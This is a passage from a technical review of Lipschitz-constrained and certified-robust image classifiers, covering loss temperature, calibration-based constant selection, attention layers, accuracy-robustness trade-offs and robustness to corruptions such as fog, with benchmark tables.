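| Margin | t = 1, m = 0 | t = 0.1, m = 0 | t = 0.1, m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (wrong answer) | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

At t = 1, images that are already safe influence training nearly as much as misclassified ones. At t = 0.1, training concentrates on misclassified images, which favours accuracy. The offset shifts some of that emphasis to images that are classified correctly but by a small margin. With L = 1, a margin of 0.2 corresponds to a certified radius of 36/255, the usual test radius, so an offset of 0.2 keeps training focused on an image until it reaches that radius. Hu and colleagues used a related loss called EMMA, which adapts the offset to the closest rival class.

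An unconstrained network can avoid this choice by scaling up all its scores, which lowers the loss without improving the certified radius. Béthune and colleagues proved that driving cross-entropy to zero on the training data makes an unconstrained network's Lipschitz constant grow to infinity. A network with a fixed constant can't scale up its scores in this way, so the temperature determines which images it favours.

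Béthune and colleagues blame the default temperature, t = 1, for part of the poor reputation of constrained networks. After tuning the loss, they reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small constrained network. A very high temperature makes training maximise the average margin regardless of how many answers are right. They proved that the resulting classifier can have an error rate close to one half even when the two classes don't overlap.

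### Choosing the constant by calibration

Dividing the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by a temperature t gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1/t, so choosing the temperature for the loss amounts to choosing L. In LiST, Chiron and colleagues choose the temperature automatically, using calibration as the criterion. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

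LiST sets aside a tenth of the training images. After each pass through the rest, it finds the temperature T that would best calibrate the network on the images set aside, and updates the constant:

L ← L / T.

The limit tightens if the network is overconfident (T above 1) and loosens if it is underconfident. For example, if L is 40 and T is 1.1, the new limit is 36.4. On CIFAR-10, L settled near 35, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of one another. Training then continues on all the images with L fixed.

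Some of their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, show the trade-off. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy under AutoAttack, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | Certified accuracy, ℓ2 radius 36/255 (0.14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.14 | 23.02 | 47.45 | 55.89 |
| L = 4 | 78.17 | 13.46 | 51.80 | 62.12 |
| L = 32 | 86.73 | 1.60 | 41.93 | 30.83 |
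| L = 128 | 88.55 | 5.51 | 32.76 | 0.77 |
| LiST, no offset | 86.59 | 0.79 | 43.29 | 34.52 |
| LiST, offset of 3 | 76.93 | 1.17 | 53.04 | 63.06 |
| PGD training, no limit on L | 86.99 | 7.67 | 61.88 | none |

Tightening the limit helps only up to a point. The network with L = 1 is worse than the one with L = 4 on every measure, because it is too constrained to fit the data with this loss. LiST without an offset produces a well-calibrated network, but its certified accuracy is little more than half the best. Adding the offset recovers the certified accuracy but lowers accuracy on clean images by ten points. The certified figure for LiST without an offset is uncertain, since another comparison by Chiron and colleagues gives 25.78% for what appears to be the same setting.

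LiST needs no attack radius, which is an advantage for a designer who doesn't know the disturbance. But it sets L from clean images alone, and good calibration on clean images has no established link to the size of the next shift. The chosen L also depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 training images instead of 50,000, it was 5.2.

The last row of the table shows that the network with a certificate was less robust to AutoAttack. At about the same clean accuracy, LiST without an offset withstood the attack on 43% of images, compared with 62% for the network trained with PGD, which has no certificate. The comparison is fair because both figures use the same norm and radius.

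### Why attention breaks the product rule

The product rule needs a finite constant for every layer, and standard attention doesn't have one. Attention lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input, called tokens. For each token, it computes a score against every token by multiplying their vectors together. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens.

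Take three tokens that are single numbers, 0, s and −s, with all the learned weights equal to 1. The token at 0 has a score of zero against every token, so its output is the plain average, 0. If it moves to a small value δ, its scores against the other two become δs and −δs, and the average shifts towards s. The output changes by about (1 + 2s²)/3 times δ:

| s | Output change per unit of input change |
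|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 67 |
| 100 | 6,667 |

The ratio grows without limit as s grows, so no finite L covers all inputs. This happens because the scores are products of inputs, so a large token amplifies changes in another one. Softmax isn't the cause, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that its output changes by at most half the change in the scores, in any ℓp norm.

Designers can restore a finite constant by limiting the size of the tokens. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) proves that its version of attention has a constant of 1 when the input vectors have length 1, and a bound that rises for longer vectors. Designers can also compute scores from the distance between tokens instead of their product. This makes the layer Lipschitz, but Brau and colleagues note that the bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Layer normalisation, another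 standard part of transformers, must also be removed because it divides by the spread of values within a token, which can be close to zero.

These repairs have not yet produced strong certificates. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LIPSHIFT*, compare image classifiers with 41 to 49 million weights on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%), ℓ2 radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
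| CertViT, distance-based attention | 75.1 | 33.1 |
| LipShiFT, shifts instead of attention | 73.6 | 65.2 |
| LiResNet, convolutions | 87.0 | 78.1 |

The last two also trained on generated images. LipShiFT keeps the general layout of a transformer but has no attention. Menon and colleagues reduce its computed constant to allow for dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. They justify this reduction only empirically, so LipShiFT's certified figure may be somewhat too high.

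In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. A designer who wants both attention and a certificate can still use randomized smoothing, with the extra computation it usually requires.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier networks at three ℓ2 radii: 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Some of the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent:

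| Network (millions of weights) | Generated images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (136) | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet (68) | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt (64) | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt (256) | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet (68) | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt (512) | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

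AOL illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It has the lowest clean accuracy in the table, but the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius among models trained without generated images. Enlarging LipNeXt without adding data raises its clean accuracy and its certified accuracy at the smallest radius, but lowers its certified accuracy at the other two radii.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1:

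| Network | Radius | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 86 million weights, generated images | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion weights | 36/255 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LiResNet, 51 million weights | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion weights | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The largest LipNeXt has about 23 times as many weights as BRONet but leads it by only half a point at the small radius, although BRONet also used generated images. The improvement is much larger at radius 1, but there the network certifies fewer than one image in four. Tests on 400 of the classes suggest that widening the layers helps more than adding layers. Quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while quadrupling the depth from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

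The usual radius, 36/255, is also small. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 0.65 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

These certified figures aren't comparable with the usual records for adversarial training. LipNeXt's 81.7% is for ℓ2 changes of up to 36/255, while the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues' network keeps under AutoAttack is for ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, which can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, twelve times LipNeXt's radius. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, though, because the ℓ2 limit lets a single pixel value change by 36/255 and the ℓ∞ limit doesn't. The certified figure is also a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while the AutoAttack figure is an upper bound.

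### Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

Constrained networks have lower clean accuracy than the best ordinary ones, and researchers disagree about why. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues argued that the conflict between accuracy and robustness can come from the data. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a version of their example. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1 and one strong feature that equals y 90% of the time. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 10y/√d and standard deviation 1.

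Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their sum divided by √d has mean 10y and standard deviation 1, so its sign is almost always correct. An attacker can reverse that mean by moving each weak feature by 20/√d, which is only 0.2 when there are 10,000 of them. A classifier that relies on the weak features then falls from almost 100% accuracy to almost zero, while one that uses only the strong feature stays at 90%.

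No classifier can avoid the conflict between accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under this attack. After the attack, an input labelled +1 with a correct strong feature looks just like a clean input labelled −1 with a misleading strong feature, so any classifier gets one of the two wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy on clean inputs can therefore have at most 9% accuracy under attack.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real images are different. In the example, the two classes overlap. In standard image collections, pictures of different classes lie well apart compared with the size of the usual attacks. An accurate and robust classifier then exists, and a simple version of the argument constructs one. Suppose every possible ship image is at least a distance of 1 from every possible bird image, and let

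score(x) = ½ · (distance from x to the nearest bird − distance from x to the nearest ship).

A perturbation changes each distance by at most the perturbation's length, so the score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Every ship scores at least 0.5 and every bird at most −0.5. The classifier therefore makes no errors, and no perturbation shorter than 0.5 changes any of its classifications.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. They add that they measured only the images in the collections, so they don't prove that a perfect classifier exists for the whole distribution. Both results can be correct, because theirs concerns separated classes and the other concerns overlapping ones. But a designer would need every possible image of a ship or bird to build the constructed classifier, and has only a sample.

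### Are constrained networks too simple?

In 2018, Huster and colleagues attributed the problem to the networks, writing that Lipschitz-based methods have "representational limitations" that may keep them from harder tasks. Béthune and colleagues countered that any ordinary network has some Lipschitz constant L, and dividing its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same answers. A limit on the constant therefore doesn't rule out any decision boundary for classification. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, which the network could only memorise.

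The rescaled network is also exactly as fragile as the original, so the argument shows that constrained networks can be accurate, but not that they can be both accurate and robust. The argument also holds only if the constrained layers can represent the rescaled function, which depends on the activation between them. For example, the absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but each of its two layers then has a constant of √2, and their product is 2. Scaling each layer down to a constant of 1 halves the output.

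Replacing ReLU with an operation that sorts pairs of values removes this problem:

1. The input layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. Sorting puts the larger value first, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The output layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

Both layers now have a constant of 1. Brau and colleagues report that networks with such sorting can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output, and that ReLU networks can too if they have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They know of no proof that this holds for functions with several outputs, such as classifiers with many classes.

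### How much data robustness needs

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested whether the architecture limits the performance of 1-Lipschitz networks. They trained the same 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 several times, changing only the loss. One setting gave 93.2% accuracy on clean images but zero certified accuracy, while another gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. One constrained network also had almost perfect certified accuracy on its training images at a radius of 1, but did much worse on new images. The networks are therefore expressive enough to be accurate or to fit their training data robustly, but they don't learn robust rules that carry over to new images.

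Prach and Lampert propose that learning a robust classifier takes far more data than learning an accurate one, and prove it for an artificial problem. Each input has many large coordinates, all +1 or −1, and one tiny coordinate whose sign gives the label. The label is also a fixed but arbitrary function of the large coordinates. An accurate classifier can use the tiny coordinate alone, but a small attack can set that coordinate to zero. A robust classifier must therefore learn the label for each combination of large coordinates separately. For 50,000 examples, the construction uses 22 large coordinates, which gives about 4.2 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of them. On the rest, no learning method can beat guessing under this attack, although a perfectly robust classifier exists.

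Real images partly resemble this problem. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most, which left 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on the remainder still reached 85% accuracy, but a 1-Lipschitz network had a certified accuracy of 9%, about the level of guessing. Much of the information that ordinary classifiers use therefore lies in differences between images that are too small for a robust classifier to use.

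On the full images, doubling the training set added about five points of certified accuracy at radius 36/255. At that rate, going from 62% to 90% would take roughly 2.4 million images instead of 50,000, and the gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. The best 1-Lipschitz network that Prach and Lampert cite was trained with an extra million generated images and reached 78.1%, short of the roughly 84% expected at that rate. They suggest that the lower quality of generated images may partly explain the shortfall. Training longer on the same images helped much less than adding data.

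## How do stability-based models fare on disturbances no one planned for?

In theory, a limit on sensitivity should help against any disturbance, because the Lipschitz inequality doesn't depend on the cause. A direct test would be to train networks with such a limit on clean images, then evaluate them on noise, blur, fog and attacks absent from training. Researchers have done this mostly with sensitivity penalties and randomized smoothing, and much less with hard constraints.

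### Hard constraints

Papers on networks with a hard Lipschitz limit usually report accuracy on clean images and certified accuracy. The main comparison by Hu and colleagues reports only these and the number of weights. There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C, the standard sets of corrupted images, though one may exist.

There is more evidence on attacks. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Chiron and colleagues, an ordinary network classifies 92.95% of clean images correctly but only 0.28% under AutoAttack with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The network with L = 128, which was trained without attacks, still classifies 32.76% correctly under the same attack, though almost none of this robustness is certified. CAAT, a variant of adversarial training, reaches 58.08% with about the same clean accuracy.

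*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) added Gaussian noise to MNIST digits and averaged accuracy over ten trials. Its constrained network was the most accurate of the methods compared at every noise level. But classifying handwritten digits is an easy task, and theory already predicts a large advantage for constrained networks under Gaussian noise.

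*Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (2024) tested 1-Lipschitz layers in a setting absent from training. In one of its data sets, a feature appears with 80% to 90% of the animals in training but only 10% of those in the test. The method combines the layers with a causal training scheme, so its results don't show the effect of the Lipschitz limit alone.

Another kind of hard limit comes from classifiers that store a few typical examples, called prototypes, and assign each input to the class of the nearest one. The distance to a prototype can change by at most the distance the input moves, so the limit holds by construction. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, describe a CIFAR-10 result by Voráček and Hein, who measured distance with LPIPS, the learned measure of visible change. Their classifier reached 80.3% accuracy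 on clean images and 40.5% certified accuracy, while an adversarially trained network reached 71.6% on clean images and 9.8% under attack. The built-in limit clearly beat attack training here, but the designers still had to choose how to measure distance.

### Jacobian penalties under noise and attack

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian at each training image. Computing this sum exactly takes one backward pass per class, so they estimated it from a single random direction:

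1. Draw a random vector v of length 1, with one entry per class.
2. Compute the gradient of v · F(x) with respect to the input x, where F(x) is the list of scores.
3. Multiply the squared length of that gradient by the number of classes.

The estimate, averaged over all directions v, equals the sum of the squares of the Jacobian's entries. For example, a Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4) has a sum of 25. The estimate is 18 if v = (1, 0) and 32 if v = (0, 1), but its average over all directions is 25. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on MNIST, and up to twice as long with a larger network on CIFAR-10.

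On MNIST, the penalty reduced the size of the Jacobian (the square root of this sum) from 32.9 to 1.1 and left clean accuracy at about 99%. The penalised network also resisted Gaussian noise better than networks trained with dropout or weight decay, which penalises large weights. However, Hoffman and colleagues had chosen the penalty's strength partly based on results under that noise. They kept the same strength on CIFAR-10, and the benefit under noise remained. On ImageNet they saw no benefit under noise, though the penalty still helped against attacks. They suggest that the network may already have been robust enough to noise without the penalty.

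The penalty also beat adversarial training on MNIST, but the comparison was uneven. The adversarial training used one-step attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.01, while the PGD test allowed changes of up to 32/255 (about 0.125).

Hoffman and colleagues also tested the MNIST networks on USPS, another collection of handwritten digits:

| Training on MNIST | Size of the Jacobian | Accuracy on USPS (%) |
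|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 32.9 | 80.4 |
| Dropout | 21.5 | 81.9 |
| Weight decay | 4.6 | 83.3 |
| Jacobian penalty | 1.1 | 81.3 |
| All three | 1.2 | 85.7 |

The Jacobian penalty produced the network least sensitive to small changes, but its gain on USPS, whose digits come from a different source, was the smallest and within the margin of error. Something other than low sensitivity evidently mattered more for these digits.

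*Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (Johansson, Engsner and colleagues, 2022) compared several penalties using small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST). One penalised the Jacobian's largest singular value, which measures the network's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction. The others were Hoffman and colleagues' penalty, weight decay, and a penalty on each layer's largest singular value. Under Gaussian noise, accuracy fell by similar amounts with all the training methods. Johansson and colleagues had chosen the penalty strengths by the loss on clean images, as a designer who didn't know about the noise would have to. This may explain why they didn't find the advantage that Hoffman and colleagues had seen.

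The tests also included PGD, a PGD variant that maximises the change in the predicted probabilities, and Square, a random search that doesn't use gradients. The penalty on the Jacobian's largest singular value worked best against the two PGD attacks on KMNIST. But every method except weight decay performed best for some combination of data set and attack, so a designer who didn't know the attack would have had no clear choice.

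On KMNIST, weight decay protected poorly against attacks even though the class boundary seemed as far from the images as it did with the other penalties. Johansson and colleagues measured that distance by sampling points at random on spheres around each image. They suggest that the shape of the loss also matters, since smooth, steep slopes make attacks easy to find. Random sampling could also have missed the nearest boundary, because with 784 pixels a boundary can be about √784 = 28 times closer in the worst direction than in a random one.

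*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compared an ordinary network with one trained with Hoffman and colleagues' penalty by computing a proven upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant near the test images. At each radius, the bounds matched the pattern of failures under ℓ2 PGD attacks. Training with a penalty can therefore produce a network that can later be proven less sensitive, at least within a small region.

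### Penalties that sample noise

Usama and Chang also tested their noise-based penalty on STL-10, a set of larger colour photographs. At a test noise of 0.3, the penalty raised accuracy from 50.7% to 68.3%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 80.4% to 78.9%. On MNIST with a test noise of 1.0, it raised accuracy from 65% to 78%.

They set out to handle realistic distortions but tested only Gaussian noise. They argue that any mild distortion turns an image x into x plus a small term, which Gaussian noise can imitate. But the effect of that term depends on its direction as well as its size, as with the shadow on the four-pixel ship. They also didn't compare their model with a network trained on the same noisy copies without the penalty. In Rajput's similar experiment, training without the penalty produced most of the benefit.

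Khan and colleagues provide a better test of transfer because they trained with Gaussian noise and tested with attacks. They placed a prototype classifier on top of a deep network and penalised the network when noise changed its features too much. If the classifier's prediction is stable within a distance r in feature space, and the network is L-Lipschitz near the input, the prediction is stable within r/L in input space. On MNIST, the combined model kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD with ε = 0.20, while networks without the penalty failed almost completely.

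This robustness isn't certified, because the penalty applies only at sampled points. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. Khan and colleagues note that 48 of 49 published defences were less accurate under AutoAttack than originally reported, 13 of them by more than ten points, so their own figure could also be lower under a stronger test. Their experiments varied the final classifier and the penalty but didn't include adversarial training.

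### Certified networks in fog

The strongest evidence against stability-based methods comes from Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*. They computed certificates for networks trained for randomized smoothing, using the corrupted images in CIFAR-10-C. They measured the average certified radius, which counts a wrong answer as zero. They trained and certified with noise of standard deviation 0.25 and used 100,000 noisy copies for each certificate.

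The basic method, which trains on images with Gaussian noise, had an average radius of 0.461 on clean images. The average fell to 0.435 on a group of corruptions that includes noise, pixelation and JPEG compression, to 0.353 on blur and warping, and to 0.301 on brightness changes, fog, frost, snow and low contrast. Within that last group, it was 0.187 on fog and 0.137 on low contrast, which are 59% and 70% below the clean-image average. Two stronger training methods for smoothing, SmoothAdv and MACER, had larger radii on clean images but the same weakness.

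A large certified radius on clean images gave little protection against fog. This doesn't contradict the certificates, since a foggy image can lie far from the original.

Sun and colleagues argue that these corruptions aren't simply too hard, because three networks without certificates kept high accuracy on all of them. However, they chose those networks from the top of a CIFAR-10-C leaderboard. They also scored those networks by accuracy but the smoothed networks by radius, and these measures can differ because an image can be easy to classify and still lie close to images of another class.

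Low contrast reduces the maximum certified radius of any classifier because it brings images closer together. Suppose a ship and a bird have the same average colour and are a distance of 2 apart. If their contrast falls to 30%, they are only 0.6 apart, and no classifier can have a certified radius above 0.3 for both. Brightening all images equally leaves the distances between them unchanged, unless pixels reach their maximum value. The average radius under brightness changes was 0.439, nearly as high as on clean images. Some of the loss under low contrast therefore comes from the images themselves and would affect a 1-Lipschitz network too.

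### The frequency account

Sun and colleagues attribute the losses to the kind of noise used in training. A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the image, as fog does, while high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next. In natural images, a wave's strength falls roughly with the square of its frequency, so waves at frequency 16, the highest in a CIFAR-10 image, are about 256 times weaker than waves at frequency 1. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it is strongest relative to the image at high frequencies. Training on it mainly teaches the network to tolerate high-frequency changes.

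To check this, they added one wave at a time to the test images, always with an ℓ2 norm of 4. The average certified radius stayed high for high-frequency waves, but was below 0.3 for low and middle frequencies with all three training methods. This is better evidence for the frequency account than the fog results, because adding a wave doesn't reduce the contrast of the original image.

Their remedy, FourierMix, widens the range of changes seen in training:

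1. Multiply the strength of each wave in an image by a random factor, between 0.8 and 1.2 at the mildest setting and 0.4 and 1.6 at the strongest.
2. Shift the position of each wave by a limited random amount.
3. Blend the result with a randomly rotated, stretched or shifted copy.
4. Average three such blends with random weights, then mix in the original.

A further term in the loss penalises disagreement between predictions, both across noisy copies of one version and across the different versions. Some of the average certified radii on CIFAR-10:

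| Training | Clean | Noise, pixelation, JPEG | Blur, warping | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.187 | 0.137 |
| Gaussian noise, consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.235 | 0.185 |
| FourierMix | 0.455 | 0.453 | 0.386 | 0.220 | 0.160 |
| FourierMix, two-level consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.275 | 0.220 |

The full method reduces the loss under fog from 59% to 49% and under low contrast from 70% to 59%. Much of the improvement comes from the consistency penalty. Over all fifteen corruptions, adding it to ordinary noise training raises the average radius from 0.363 to 0.439, and the full method reaches 0.460. On ImageNet-C, adding the penalty raises the average radius from 0.256 to 0.395, and FourierMix with a consistency penalty reaches only 0.399. The penalty discourages output changes between noisy copies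 of an input, so it is a sensitivity penalty. These results are therefore evidence for such penalties as well as against plain smoothing.

Sun and colleagues expect other certified methods to have the same weakness, but they didn't test any. Hard Lipschitz constraints don't require training on Gaussian noise, so the frequency-based explanation may not apply to them.

### Adjusting the noise to each image

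*Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (Jeong, Kim and Shin, 2022) improves smoothing without adding new kinds of distortion. During training, the method estimates how often the network classifies noisy copies of each image correctly. If the network gets three of four copies right, the method usually trains on only the three or so with the lowest loss, so that copies the network is unlikely to get right don't reduce its accuracy elsewhere. For an image that the network almost always gets right, the method instead searches near each noise sample for a more damaging one.

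This raised certified robustness and also improved results on various common corruptions compared with other training methods for smoothing. The weakness that Sun and colleagues found may therefore depend on how training uses the noise as well as on the noise itself.

### From photographs to sketches

Some shifts change the whole style or setting of a picture. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on several kinds of picture and tested them on a kind that training had left out. PACS contains photos, art, cartoons and sketches, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife pictures from cameras in different places. The attacks were AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. Accuracy in per cent:

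| Data and training | Clean, familiar | Clean, new | Attacked, familiar | Attacked, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, ordinary | 94.7 | 80.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| PACS, PGD | 92.8 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 56.7 |
| TerraIncognita, ordinary | 86.7 | 44.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TerraIncognita, PGD | 71.6 | 27.5 | 52.9 | 4.0 |

Training against attacks lowered clean accuracy on the new pictures in both datasets. Most of the robustness carried over on PACS, but it nearly vanished at new camera sites. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of this loss, because accuracy under attack fell from 74% of clean accuracy at familiar sites to 14% at new ones. This fits Roth and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive mainly near its training data. A hard Lipschitz limit holds at every input, so its certificates could weaken at a new site only if the network's margins or accuracy fell.

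Alhamoud and colleagues also certified smoothed networks on PACS, against pixel changes and against deformations such as rotation. Certified robustness carried over to a style not seen in training, and a stronger network, a vision transformer, did better than a ResNet-50 on both familiar and new styles. A standard measure of visual similarity didn't predict how well the robustness carried over. Photos differed most from the other styles by that measure, yet robustness carried over best to photos.

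### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares hard-constrained and adversarially trained networks on common corruptions at equal clean accuracy. Clean accuracy has to match because a network that starts ten points behind may also finish behind in fog, whatever its sensitivity. A fair comparison would need several other features:

- Both methods use the same training images and augmentation, and networks of similar size. The designer trains several versions of each, with different Lipschitz limits and attack radii. The radii should include small ones, since Kireev and colleagues found that those worked best on corruptions.
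- The choice of versions uses clean images only, not the test corruptions.
- Every network gets an accuracy score on each corruption and on attacks that none of them trained on. Certified radii appear separately, because adversarially trained networks have none.
- An ordinary network and one trained on Gaussian noise serve as controls.

Chiron and colleagues have already trained two suitable networks, one with L = 32 and one with PGD, and both have a clean accuracy of about 87%. Testing them on CIFAR-10-C would require 750,000 classifications per network and no new training. The comparison would show whether the PGD-trained network's 20-point lead under AutoAttack extends to blur and fog, though not whether the same result holds for other limits or larger photographs. The results for fog and low contrast should be reported separately from the average because attack training and smoothing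 both do badly on them.

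## What does a stability constraint still assume?

A certificate with radius ε gives the same guarantee as a perfect defence against an ℓ2 ball of radius ε, so one objection is that a limit on the Lipschitz constant is just another attack model. The designer claims to know nothing about the disturbance, but has still chosen a way to measure distance and usually a target size, and has assumed that the correct label stays the same within that size. Brau and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that robustness and certification both require a decision about what "small" means.

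### Which changes count as small?

A certificate in one norm also gives a certificate in the others, but the conversion can be very wasteful. For an input of d numbers,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the usual ℓ2 test radius of 36/255 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to 0.65/255. Ordinary disturbances are far longer:

| Disturbance to a CIFAR-10-sized image | Largest change to any value | ℓ2 length | Multiple of 36/255 |
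|---|---|---|---|
| Thin haze: 10% white mixed into a picture of average brightness 0.5 | up to 0.1 | at least 2.8 | 20 |
| Every value brighter by 0.1 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 39 |
| A vertical edge moves sideways by one pixel | 0.6 | 5.9 | 42 |

In the last row, the picture has brightness 0.2 to the left of the edge and 0.8 to the right. Moving the edge by one pixel changes one column of 32 pixels, each with three colour values, so the change has length 0.6 × √96, or about 5.9, though a person would hardly notice it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same point about rotations and translations, which norm-based guarantees are unlikely to cover.

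A disturbance outside the certified radius can still be harmless, as equal dimming is for the four-pixel ship. That tolerance comes from the training data or the architecture, as it would in an unconstrained network, and not from the constraint.

Another reply is to choose a better distance, since the Lipschitz proof works with any distance between inputs. Brau and colleagues describe a certificate for text by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that uses an extended form of edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. Under this distance, an inserted word can count as a small change. One pass through the network certifies its output against a certain number of edits.

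For images, the ideal distance would place every picture of a ship closer to every other ship than to any bird. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, proves that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because a program that had it could classify any new picture perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. The ℓ2 norm is far from this ideal. In one of the paper's examples, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm is invisible.

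### A measure that depends on direction and place

A norm ignores the direction of a change and the image it applies to. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose a measure that uses both. They call a direction unsafe at an image x if moving far enough along it changes the correct label. The threat of a perturbation δ is

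threat(x, δ) = max over unsafe directions u of [ max(δ·u, 0) / g(x, u) ],

where u has length 1 and g(x, u) is the distance from x to the edge of its true class in that direction. With exact values of g, no perturbation with a threat below 1 changes the correct label.

Nobody knows the true edges, so in practice they use 50 training images from each of the other classes. The directions from x towards those images serve as the unsafe directions, and half the distance to each image serves as g. Suppose the only such image for the four-pixel ship is a bird whose left-hand pixels are 0.2 darker and right-hand pixels 0.2 brighter. It lies at a distance of 0.4, so g is 0.2:

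| Perturbation | ℓ2 length | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Left column −0.1, right column +0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Left column +0.1, right column −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| All four pixels −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Muthukumar and colleagues tested the threat measure on ImageNet with 150 corruptions (30 types at five severities). For comparison, they treated the difference between two photographs of different classes as a label-changing perturbation. Any ℓ∞ limit that excluded the label-changing perturbations also excluded many harmless corruptions. A single limit on the threat measure could exclude the label-changing perturbations and still admit most of the corruptions. The most severe weather and digital corruptions, such as heavy fog, remain a problem because they still scored as high threats.

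The measure needs labelled examples of the task, but a designer can use it without knowing which disturbances to expect. It is only an estimate, because fifty images per class can miss unsafe directions and halving the distance is a rule of thumb. Muthukumar and colleagues use it to re-score existing networks rather than to certify them. XCiT-L12 had 4% accuracy when they limited attacks to an ℓ∞ size of 16/255, and 17% when they also limited the threat. A smaller set of attacks can only raise accuracy, and attacks designed for this set would probably lower the 17% figure.

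### The radius returns through the training loss

The Lipschitz inequality contains no ε, but the training loss usually does. Brau and colleagues give a typical offset for the correct class's score as √2 · L · ε, exactly the margin that a certificate of radius ε requires. GloRo builds the target in differently, by adding an extra "no answer" class whose score is

highest rival score + √2 · L · ε.

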